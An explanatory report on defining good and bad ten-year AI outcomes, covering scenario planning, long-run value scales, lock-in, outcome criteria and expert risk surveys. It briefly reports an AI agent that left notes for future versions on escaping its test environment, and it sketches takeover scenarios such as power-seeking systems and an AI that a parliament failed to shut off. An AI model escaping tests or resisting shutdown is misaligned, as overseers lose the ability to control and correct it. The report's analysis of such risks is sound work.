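# Defining good and bad ten-year outcomes for AI

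## What the exercise is and where it comes from

A ten-year outcome for artificial intelligence (AI) is a short description of the world about a decade from now, after AI has gone well or badly, with some explanation of how it got there. Forecasters, government offices, AI researchers and newspaper columnists write them, often in pairs. Here is an invented pair, set in December 2036.

In the good outcome, AI systems do most office work and a large part of laboratory science. Ordinary incomes have risen in rich and poor countries, and doctors can manage two or three cancers that used to kill. Any elected government can switch off a system it distrusts, and some have done so.

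In the bad outcome, AI systems do the same work just as well, but four companies own nearly all of them. In 2033 a parliament ordered one system shut off, but it stayed on because everyone involved knew that the hospitals and the electricity grid could no longer run without it. Elections still take place, but their results don't change much.

The two outcomes deliberately involve the same technology and differ in who gains from it and whether anyone can still stop it. Most such pairs are rougher. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*, Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, expects AI to be in charge of the world by 2036 and puts the chance that it wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. His best case is "incredible abundance for all". These bad and good outcomes are hard to compare because they are different sorts of statement. The claim about who is in charge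 has a date. The extinction figure has a probability but, as NDTV reports it, no date. The abundance claim has neither, and comes with no explanation of how people would get there.

### Forecast, scenario and vision

Take the sentence "AI will design new medicines" and make it do three different jobs.

As a forecast it becomes: *AI systems will have designed at least half of the new medicines that the US drug regulator approves in 2036; probability 30%.* The number is made up, but the form is right. In January 2037 somebody can count the approvals. (A forecaster who gave 30% to one thing that failed to happen has not made a mistake. Only a long run of such forecasts shows whether the percentages were any good.)

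The following example is a scenario. *By 2029 AI systems propose most of the molecules that drug companies test. Patient trials become the bottleneck, so companies move them to countries with looser rules. Two trials go badly in 2031, regulators respond with a shared licensing scheme, and by 2036 half of each year's new medicines come from AI systems.* The scenario includes no probability, and its author need not think it is the most likely course of events. A critic would ask whether each step could follow from the one before, and whether companies and regulators would behave like that.

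Stated as a vision, the outcome might be *Nobody dies for lack of a medicine that AI could have designed.* People can decide whether they want this. It has no date or route, and it doesn't need them because its purpose is to name a direction.

Financial Express' *AI and 2030* relays a forecast by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade.

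Of these terms, "scenario" causes the most trouble. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reports that even the field's own scholars admit to confusion about what a scenario is. Some use the word for a snapshot of a future state, others for the course of events leading to it, and some call a forecast a scenario if it comes with a high and a low variant. A ten-year outcome needs both a snapshot, so that readers have something to judge, and a course of events, so that they have a reason to believe it.

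### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what *will* happen, explorative scenarios what *can* happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a target the user already has. Each kind has two versions. In the terms of FoAM's *Scenario methods*, predictive scenarios are forecasts or what-ifs, explorative scenarios are external or strategic, and normative scenarios are preserving or transforming.

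AI has examples of all three. Surveys of researchers are predictive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which the median answer for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Being Human in 2035* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) is a looser example with a ten-year horizon. It canvasses experts who expect significant change in how people think and act by 2035. A what-if would examine whether such expectations change if, say, governments cap the computing power that a company may use.

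Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* is explorative. It starts from two unknowns: whether AI-automated research speeds progress up or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. From these it builds five scenarios with two endings each. The UK government's scenarios for 2030 are also explorative. Explorative work can be much more modest. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) had 119 people in the European Union, including journalists, technology developers and ordinary news readers, each write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news in five years' time. The aim was to collect harms that specialists might not think of.

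The normative kind includes *AI 2040: Plan A* and *AI in 2035*. The first is by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, which calls it a positive vision of how humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, as quoted in Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). The second is a hopeful sketch written from the perspective of 2025. It lists its assumptions, including that no fundamental leap towards human-level AI occurs and that generally useful AI agents are still ten years off. A reader at the end of 2026 can check these against the news, which most hopeful sketches don't make possible.

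These kinds of scenario mix in practice. Qubit describes AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the same group, as a month-by-month forecast, but also reports that the group intends such documents as strategic scenarios, not predictions. Pairs of good and bad outcomes also mix kinds, often without the author noticing. The bad outcome tends to be explorative ("this could happen") and the good one normative ("this is how we would like to get there"), so the reader ends up comparing a risk with a plan.

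### From RAND and Shell to AI

Art Kleiner, in *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business), traces the method to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, an acquaintance of Kahn's in the film business, suggested calling them scenarios. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) dates the start to the 1960s instead. The earlier date probably refers to Kahn's stories and the later one to the formal method. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener eventually defined a scenario as an imagined chain of events, written to make readers notice what causes what and where somebody has to make a choice, and *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) still uses that definition.

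A French school grew up at the same time. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write in *Living in the Futures* that the Americans came to focus on probability and the French on what *should* happen, while the oil company Royal Dutch Shell avoided both and required only that a scenario be plausible. These three approaches roughly match the predictive, normative and explorative kinds, which researchers tabulated decades later.

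Before Shell turned to scenarios, it tried a planning system, introduced in 1965, that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Pierre Wack, who later ran the company's scenario team, explains what was wrong with this approach in *Scenarios* (1985). He argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. They work while conditions are stable and fail at turning points, when a company most needs them. In his example, the median of five prominent forecasts from the summer of 1981 was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

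In 1971 Shell tried using scenarios. The first set had four: no surprises, a much larger tax take by oil-producing governments, low growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. They were consistent and covered a wide range, but the top managers could not use them. Wack thought this was because his team had merely put numbers on uncertainties everyone already knew about. Two AI scenarios that differ only in whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2045 have the same fault.

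For the second round, the team studied what each producer country would want. They estimated that Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then start to fall, so Iran would have good reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. Kleiner writes that during 1972 and early 1973 the planners warned that oil, then $2 a barrel, could go as high as $10. The embargo came in October 1973, and by 1975 the price had reached $13.

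This founding success story deserves a little skepticism because much of it comes from people who worked at Shell, especially Wack. Wilkinson and Kupers also worked there, but they record that the company nearly closed the scenario operation at least three times and that its top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s. Outside Shell, Abdelwahed and colleagues report mixed evidence that scenario planning corrects its users' biases.

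Shell generally avoided good and bad futures because, as Wilkinson and Kupers put it, "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell." But there is at least one strong counterexample. In 1987 Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American who had taken his cue from Wack, published two scenarios for South Africa. On the "low road", whites fought to keep apartheid, and on the "high road", they accepted a multiracial society and went for growth. The book was a bestseller, and Kleiner reports that it gets credit for helping white South Africans see the value of a peaceful transition, though it is unclear how much it deserves. Sunter's scenarios diverged at a choice that his own readers had to make, and neither was simply declared to be perfect or terrible. Good and bad AI outcomes are more useful when they are built the same way.

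AI researchers came to the method late. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe a 2009 workshop at which 13 specialists tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. The specialists mostly favoured roadmaps that matched their own research, and the workshop produced a loose collection of milestones. In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed using techniques from scenario planning instead. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommended that AI companies use scenario analysis to identify catastrophic risks.

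### What it is for when nobody can defend the odds

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, make the case by analogy with defence. Planners argue about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they do not wait for agreement before working out a response. They pick contingencies that are plausible, would matter a great deal and need preparation. (RAND discloses that language models drafted this report and that humans directed and checked it. The argument is an old one in defence planning and does not depend on who typed it.)

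*Scenario planning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes two more specific uses. First, a scenario can come with early indicators, so that people recognise which future they are heading into and act sooner. Sarma and colleagues suggest some for AI, such as systems finishing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, anyone planning on slow progress should reconsider. The second use is to look for what all the scenarios have in common. In both of the scenarios that opened this section, AI does most office work, so a government could start preparing for displaced clerks without deciding which scenario is more likely.

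Scenarios that are not assigned probabilities can still include futures that look unlikely. Kahn and Wiener, in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, count plausibility as a great virtue but warn against considering only the most probable situations, because history regularly produces events that observers would have found implausible beforehand. Without probabilities, however, a treasury doesn't know how to divide its money between scenarios.

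### The terms, and where AI stands

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI able to do most human intellectual work, but definitions vary. Koessler and Schuett require performance at or above the human level on a wide variety of cognitive tasks, while Sarma and colleagues require the ability to do most economically valuable work. The definition matters because forecasts can depend on it. One survey gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

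*Alignment* is the match between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers or operators intended it to have. *Misuse* is harm that people intentionally cause with AI, and it can happen even when the AI does exactly what its operators intend. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) defines misuse as catastrophic when the harm reaches global or national scale. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct or stop the AI. Koessler and Schuett describe a version in which a capable, power-seeking system gathers resources until it can sideline human concerns. Bad outcomes can also occur without misuse or loss of control, as when competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety.

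METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. A year later, that estimate is best read as a minimum for what AI can do. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it described as instrumental in its own creation. Financial Express reported that by June, when the UK scenarios came out, AI systems were already working with high autonomy in some areas and outperforming experts in certain domains. NDTV, citing a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, said that during 2026 an OpenAI agent left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape its test environment.

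At this rate, AI could change a great deal in ten years. The International AI Safety Report, an annual survey of the science, needed two interim updates in 2025 because capabilities were advancing too quickly for its schedule. The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the estimate from a survey taken a year before. Progress could also stall, which widens the range of possible outcomes for 2036. Sarma and colleagues list a technical plateau, tight credit and a public backlash among the possible causes of a stall.

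### The steps in order

1. Choose the horizon, either a calendar date such as December 2036 or a period that starts with some event.
2. State the outcome criterion, the test by which the world at the end counts as good, bad or mixed.
3. Set milestones, dated events or measurements that an outsider could check on the way.
4. Pick the few factors that matter most and whose direction nobody knows, and combine them into a small set of scenarios.
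5. Write the decade that goes badly, cause by cause.
6. Write the decade that goes well, in as much detail.
7. Attach probabilities, or give the reason for leaving them off.
8. Check the scenarios against events as the years pass, and revise them.

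## Choosing the horizon: ten years, a hundred years or a billion

Anyone who defines a ten-year outcome has to name a date for judging it, and that date largely determines what evidence will be available. In December 2036 there will be payrolls, death registers, court records and election results. Economists can work out who has a job and what it pays, doctors can compare cancer deaths with those of 2026, and lawyers can find out whether a company obeyed an order to shut down a system, and what happened to the company if it didn't. People with opposing politics could agree on most of these facts, even if they disagreed about which ones matter.

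Ten years is too short to confirm some good outcomes, such as a doubling of the human lifespan. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, opens with this and other hopes from "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. By 2036, a regulator might approve a drug meant to double lifespan. But somebody aged 60 that year would not turn 150 until 2126, so most of the people who could confirm that the drug works are not born yet. In 2036, someone judging the outcome could check only whether fewer 60-year-olds were dying.

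### A hundred years: living with the machines

A century is long enough for a constitution to fail, and for people to settle into some relationship with machines that do everything better than they do. Several writers have described such relationships, and most assume that growth has made a comfortable life cheap and that human labour is no longer worth much.

In a libertarian future, ordinary humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and AI systems coexist under strict property rights. Land becomes so valuable that anyone who owns a little can lease it to robots and live off the rent. This arrangement may not last, because the most intelligent machines could trick owners into signing their land away, and beings free to reproduce without limit might multiply until their descendants can barely survive.

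The physicist Max Tegmark describes a benevolent AI ruler that abolishes disease, poverty and crime, then divides Earth into sectors with their own laws. In this scenario, many people are still dissatisfied because humans no longer shape their collective future. A less intrusive "gatekeeper" AI would block rival superintelligences and otherwise leave people alone. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has advocated a "Nanny AI" that would also slow technology down so that society could catch up. Jerry Kaplan, who wrote a book on AI and work, imagines humans living on a reserve, like chimpanzees. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that ending up as the robots' pampered pets would be good for the human race.

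People can judge these pictures by their ordinary political opinions, because the pictures include rulers, laws and complaints. But they have no dates and little detail about how the world would get there, so most of them are visions, including some that few people would want. Someone writing about 2036 can still use them to judge which future an event would bring closer. For example, a 2033 law that let AI systems own land would be a step towards the libertarian version.

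### A billion years: shares of the universe

The longest horizon comes from an argument about the cosmic endowment, the resources that life from Earth could eventually reach. Because the universe is expanding, no one starting from Earth could ever get farther than around 16 billion light years. Settling much of the space within that limit could multiply the room for life by something like 10^32. If more resources mean more good lives, then almost everything of value will happen later and away from Earth. A decade on Earth would then matter mainly through its effect on who ends up using those resources and what they use them for.

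The first instalment is close by. As Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out, the Sun gives off about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence.)

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has sorted possible futures on this scale into seven bins, using many distinctions supplied by his colleague Rob Bensinger. The bins cover all of the universe that humanity could reach before running into the cosmic horizon or the defended borders of an alien civilisation.

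| Bin | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value comes about |
| Weak Utopia | Below 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilisations, whose people lead safer and more satisfying lives and suffer far less pointless misfortune |
| Pretty Good | Below that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person of about 2022 |
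| Conscious Meh | Below that, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Suppose the good 2036 from the start of this report lasted for a million years, but nobody ever left the solar system. Most people alive today would be delighted. Soares's scale would put this outcome far short of Pretty Good, in one of the two Meh bins, because nearly all of the reachable universe would stay empty. One of those bins, Unconscious Meh, includes Soares's example of a universe of tiny molecular squiggles.

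Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, set a lower bar in a Manifold prediction market titled *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. An outcome counts as "okay" if it reaches at least 20% of the maximum "cosmopolitan" value that a successful transition to superintelligence could have attained, and if existing humans escape death and other awful fates. Cosmopolitan value includes what is good for minds very unlike ours. Success means carrying out what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

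Traders bet on *why* an okay outcome came about, assuming that it did, so the prices don't show how likely an okay outcome is. In one copy of the market, the leading answer, at 17%, was that some simple way of training an AI to be kind works.

Yudkowsky's definition combines two horizons. People alive now will notice if they are dying, but no human will ever be able to verify that the 20% threshold was met. He makes one exception for cases where civilisation collapses before powerful AGI and a wiser one replaces it, which can count as okay even if many living people die.

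Critics asked why 20% should be okay when 0.00002% is not, since even a tiny share of the reachable universe could hold a magnificent human civilisation. One argued that somebody who plays Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket has done okay if he survives and doesn't win the lottery. A defender replied that both shares feel infinite from our present position, but that getting a million times less than was possible is a real loss. The two sides agree about the physics but disagree about whether a good life for everyone now alive is most of what matters or a negligible part of it.

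A third scale comes from *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, partly written with Fin Moorhouse. The scale compares futures with the "best feasible future", the one humanity would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of its prospects. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" one has at least 50%.

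MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a future in which humanity survives to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Taking those figures as exactly 80% and 10%, he compares two complete successes:

- Removing every risk to survival makes a 10%-value future 20 percentage points more likely. The gain is 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future.
- Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible raises its value from 10% to 100%, with an 80% chance that humanity is there to enjoy it. The gain is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%.

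The second gain is 36 times the first. If survival is 95% likely and the surviving future is worth 5%, the ratio becomes 361. Both ratios depend heavily on the starting guesses, and they compare only the sizes of the two problems, not whether anyone can solve either.

The three scales put their bars in quite different places. Consider a future that reaches 30% of what was possible and in which no living person came to grief. Yudkowsky would call it okay. MacAskill would say that it falls short of mostly great, and Soares could put it no higher than Weak Utopia. A future with the 10% that MacAskill used in his example would fail Yudkowsky's test. (The comparison is rough, since the three do not define the maximum in quite the same way.)

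The way value combines might explain such low expectations. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* considers the possibility that the value of a future is a product of several factors, so that doing badly on any one of them loses most of the total. With five factors, each at 80% of its best, a future would have no serious flaw but would reach only about 33% of the best possible value (0.8⁵), too little to count as even mostly great.

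The same essay separates "fussy" ethical views, on which few futures come close to the best, from "easygoing" ones, on which many do. The cosmic endowment argument needs a premise about how value grows with resources. On some views, such as total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, value can grow without limit. A reader who thinks that a peaceful, healthy and free Earth is already close to the best possible outcome can accept the astronomy without being persuaded by the argument.

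### Two worlds in 2036

People who use different horizons can rank the same two worlds in opposite orders because they are judging different things. In one hypothetical world, incomes have doubled by December 2036, nobody is at war, and one party, which no one can ever remove, controls the AI systems that run the police, the courts and the army. In the other, incomes have fallen by a fifth, governments collapse every year or so, and there have been two regional wars, but control of AI is widely shared and people can still reverse any decision.

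On income, health and peace, the rich world does far better. For the far future, suppose that its ruling party goes on to impose its own idea of a good life, worth 5% of the best feasible future. Suppose also that the poor world has a 30% chance of destroying itself and that, if it survives, its future is worth 20% on average. Its expected value is 0.7 × 20%, or 14%, nearly three times that of the rich world. The rich world comes out ahead only if the poor world's chance of destroying itself is above 75%. Nobody can measure these numbers, so a firm ranking at this horizon mostly reflects what its author already believed.

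On a strict reading, neither world meets Yudkowsky's definition, because the rich world falls short of 20% and existing humans have died in wars in the poor one.

Barak reaches an answer much more simply. In his view, a future under the control of an AI or a small group of unelected people is not good "even if we are materially well off". That test can be applied in 2036, and it counts against a rich world under such control without relying on claims about the distant future. Much of the apparent conflict between the short view and the long one arises because the ten-year list leaves out power.

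The word "ever" is still a problem. A judge in 2036 would see that one party had won and its opponents had lost, but couldn't confirm that no one can ever remove it, because that claim also covers 2136 and beyond. At most, the judge could check for the conditions that would make removal hard.

### Lock-in and viatopia

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes very hard to reverse. It is the proposed link between the horizons because, if something locks in by 2036, a judge can learn about the next century by looking at the world in 2036.

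AI could make lock-in easier. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that even democracies could turn autocratic once governments no longer need human labour for the economy or the army. Somebody could also build AI systems that are loyal, perhaps secretly, to one leader. A project that built superintelligence would have to decide whom the system obeys, and if the system were powerful enough, that decision could turn the project into something like a world government. Forethought also says that AGI could enforce a commitment indefinitely, so a law passed in 2035 might stay in force after nobody wants to keep it. The first country to reach the solar system's resources could outgrow the others without fighting them.

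Even if that is right, MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to design the best possible world and lock it in, because people know so little about what the best futures look like. But in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) also complains that almost no one has described what ought to come after superintelligence. His answer is *viatopia*, which Forethought defines as a halfway stage in which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. In *Better Futures*, he suggests it might involve very low existential risk, many moral points of view flourishing, many futures still open, and people making major decisions by careful reflection.

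In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill compared viatopia with two other approaches. He argued that utopians aim directly for an ideal society, but their ideals soon look dystopian. "Protopians" fix obvious problems one at a time, so they may miss an existential threat. His model for viatopia is the American constitutional convention, which locked in a way of making decisions and left room for experiment.

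Neither of the two invented worlds is a viatopia. The rich one has closed off its options, and the poor one has a 30% chance of destroying itself. This points to a difficulty in the idea, because the things that keep options open may also preserve dangers. MacAskill acknowledged to Wiblin that many people who worry about extinction want power concentrated for this reason, since one group in charge looks safer than a hundred groups that could each build a dangerous AI or a terrible virus. He called this "not an insane view", but he favours spreading power. He argues that any single ruler probably has mistaken values, and that people who reach absolute power tend to be unusually bad and then hear little criticism.

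Another doubt is whether AI should do the reflecting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an AI's ethics should improve on today's, much as today's improve on those of slave-owning societies. Ernest Davis, of New York University, replied that he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. On that view, some lock-in is a safety measure. MacAskill would presumably answer that people should do most of the reflecting, but he also expects them to hand more and more decisions to AI.

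Parts of viatopia are modest enough to look for in 2036. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless somebody renews them, and someone judging the outcome in 2036 could check which AI treaties have an end date. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

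### Whether this decade settles the rest

All of this matters much less if the next ten years can't determine what follows. MacAskill thinks that events can have lasting effects on the far future without ending in catastrophe, and that such effects are likely soon. The US Constitution gives his view some support. Delegates drafted it in one summer, in 1787, and it still determines who holds power in the United States. But removing slavery from it took a civil war and several amendments. The Constitution has lasted partly because people could change it, so its hold on the future is weaker than the lock-in that would determine the far future.

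Doubters often point to the record of such claims. People tend to think their own time is the most important in history, and nearly all of them must be wrong. Predictions of apocalypse or utopia have done badly so far, and the most hyped technologies have usually mattered about as much as earlier big ones. One reply is that some disasters are avoided because people take them seriously, with nuclear war in the 1970s and 1980s as the usual example. That is fair, but the same reply could excuse a false alarm. A better reply is that past inventions left rulers dependent on large numbers of people, and AI might not. The record is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it can't show whether rulers will still need large numbers of people, such as soldiers, in 2036.

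The timing is also in doubt. If lock-in requires AI that outperforms humans at every task, and the survey median of 2047 for such AI is about right, the decisive decade may start after this one ends. The years to 2036 would still matter as preparation, but a scenario in which everything is settled by then would be wrong.

MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his approach. Even if the decade shapes the far future, people may not know which actions would improve it. Forethought warns that many of its own proposals will probably be misguided or even harmful.

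The case for political lock-in is reasonably strong over decades, and perhaps over a century. Extending it to a billion years adds the assumption that no later rebellion, blunder or rival ever upsets the arrangement. In an estimate he describes as very rough and off the cuff, Soares guesses that a humanity that somehow never built superintelligence would have an 80% chance of eventually losing out to aliens or to AI that aliens had built. An estimate that leaves so much room for later surprises doesn't fit well with the idea that everything depends on the next few years.

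### Ten years from when?

A ten-year horizon can be a *calendar horizon*, which starts today, or an *event-based horizon*, which starts when something happens, such as the arrival of human-level AI. A calendar horizon that starts in December 2026 ends in December 2036 whatever happens, but nobody knows in advance when an event-based horizon will end.

Scott Alexander uses the second kind in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines a "superhuman gap" without naming a year. It starts when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten.

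Suppose two authors, Ito and Marsh, both accept Alexander's figures, and both think AI able to do most office jobs is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2032, at the end of 2035, or at some point after 2036. Ito writes that AI is as likely as not to be smarter than every human genius within four years, counting from the day AI can do most office jobs. Marsh writes that there is only a 25% chance of AI that smart by the end of 2036. A newspaper would present Ito as an optimist and Marsh as a sceptic, even though they share the same assumptions.

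| Office-job AI arrives | Years left before the end of 2036 | Chance that the gap closes in time |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | 4 | 50% |
| End of 2035 | 1 | 25% |
| After 2036 | 0 | 0% |

The average of the last column is 25%, which is Marsh's number. The two authors agree about everything and only measure their horizons from different starting points. This calculation assumes that the gap is no shorter when the first kind of AI arrives late, which may be wrong. Converting between the two kinds of horizon always requires probabilities for when the event happens, which authors often leave out.

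The confusion also affects descriptions of daily life. Alexander expects superhuman AI to arrive, in most cases, before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy. If he is right, two accurate accounts of 2036 could look very different, because machines could reason better than every physicist while clerks still work at their desks.

Event-based clocks do have uses. Forethought suggests that a law could expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing, or that limits on claiming resources in space could begin once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. If progress were very fast, a 20-year law might span more change than its drafters could imagine. A law tied to computing would expire sooner in that case, and later if progress stalled.

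Barak combines the two kinds. His title gives 2030, but he says it could as well be 2035 or 2040, and he asks readers to imagine that the transition to AGI has gone very badly in "the next decade or so". A short horizon suits his purpose, which is to compare possible measures, because a measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, allowing only a few trusted organisations to use the strongest models may hinder a terrorist while helping those organisations to dominate everyone else. Governments face that choice now, and its effects could well show within five or ten years. In a story set in 2126, those effects would be hard to separate from a century of other causes.

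A fixed date, such as December 2036, is better for an outcome that other people are supposed to check. The author can add any event-based claim as a conditional with its own deadlines, such as *if AI can do 90% of office jobs by 2032, then by 2036 at least one country will have passed a law limiting how many of those jobs AI may take over*. If AI can't do those jobs by 2032, the claim lapses and doesn't count as right or wrong.

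## Deciding what counts as good and bad

Two people can read the same records in 2036 and still disagree about whether the decade went well. An economist may call it a success because incomes have risen by half, while a lawyer may disagree because one company runs the software in every court. To write an *outcome criterion* that settles such cases in advance, an author has to choose which dimensions of life count, set a threshold for each, and specify the baseline to compare 2036 against.

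### Dimensions, thresholds and a baseline

Five dimensions cover most of what people argue about: survival, human control, the spread of power, welfare and reversibility. They overlap, but any of them can fail without the others failing. People could be alive and rich but have no way to stop the systems that run their economy. A government could have perfect control over its AI and use it to control everybody else. Companies might also become more powerful than governments, which was among the top concerns of the 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Reversibility is easy to overlook because a country that likes its arrangements has little reason to test whether it could undo them.

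One possible criterion sets a floor and a target for each dimension, using invented numbers. A world that falls below the floor has failed badly on that dimension, and one that reaches the target has done well on it.

| Dimension | What a judge would check in December 2036 | Floor | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Deaths since 2026 in disasters that AI caused or made possible | Under 1 million | Under 10,000 |
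| Human control | Longest time an operator took to obey a lawful order to shut down an AI system | A month | A day |
| Spread of power | Largest share of the world's AI computing power under one company or government | Under 50% | Under 25% |
| Welfare | Median income worldwide, after inflation | No lower than in 2026 | At least 30% higher |
| Reversibility | How long hospitals, banks and power grids keep going in drills without their main AI supplier | A day | A month |

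An outsider could apply these thresholds without sharing the author's politics. Nobody could do that with "humanity keeps meaningful control of AI", because two people who knew all the facts could still disagree about what is meaningful. But a precise measure can miss what it is meant to track. A party that owned only 10% of the computing power might still command the army. A careful author would add a second check, such as whether every government that lost an election left office.

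The baseline is easy to overlook. Suppose incomes would have grown by 2% a year without advanced AI, or about 22% over ten years. If they are 15% higher in 2036, people are better off than in 2026 but worse off than they would have been without it. Someone deciding whether to build advanced AI needs the comparison with a world without it. Nobody can observe that world, so the thresholds above use 2026 as the baseline. An author who wants both comparisons can publish the trend they think would have continued without AI. A judge can then check the arithmetic, but not whether the trend would have continued.

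### How existing surveys word it

The best-known scale comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

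Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,704 researchers answered this question in the 2023 round. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. Almost two-thirds of the 2023 respondents gave some chance to both extremes.

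The scale's five categories have names but no thresholds between them. A permanent dictatorship under which everyone lives to 100 could go in either of the bad categories. The question is about the "overall impact" of the machines, which suggests a comparison with a world without them, but each respondent has to decide whether to make that comparison. The question also has no date. Anyone using the scale for 2036 would have to add a deadline, a baseline and a description of each category.

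The format seems to affect the answers too. The same researchers each answered one of three more direct questions, and 1,321 of them gave their probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2%. Such an outcome would surely count as extremely bad, so the extremely bad category should have averaged at least 16.2%, but it averaged 9%. The five-step question also assumes that powerful machines exist, which should raise its figure if anything. Perhaps people put less in the last category when they have five to fill. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the direct question made little difference, with a mean of 14.4% from a separate group of 655.

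AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed responses from 1,580 people. The mean answer to the direct question was 18.3%, and the median had doubled to 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 25.

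Similar scales can produce similar numbers that mean different things. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 9.7% of the 103 researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term impact. That figure is the share of researchers who chose that answer, while the similar 9% from AI Impacts is the average probability across all respondents, including the optimists.

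The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, defined bad outcomes by how many people die instead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its 2022 tournament, in which 169 forecasters spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000.

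The median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median expert gave 12%. Grace and colleagues report that the medians for extinction caused by AI by the same date were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Both groups were forecasting the same events, and the tournament's organisers had hoped that discussion and prize money would bring their estimates together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that they mostly failed to converge.

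These definitions are easy to apply but leave a lot out. Under them, a plague that killed 9% of humanity, roughly 750 million people, would not be a catastrophe. A world in which nobody died but AI systems permanently took over all decisions would not be one either, although AI Impacts' wording about disempowerment would cover it.

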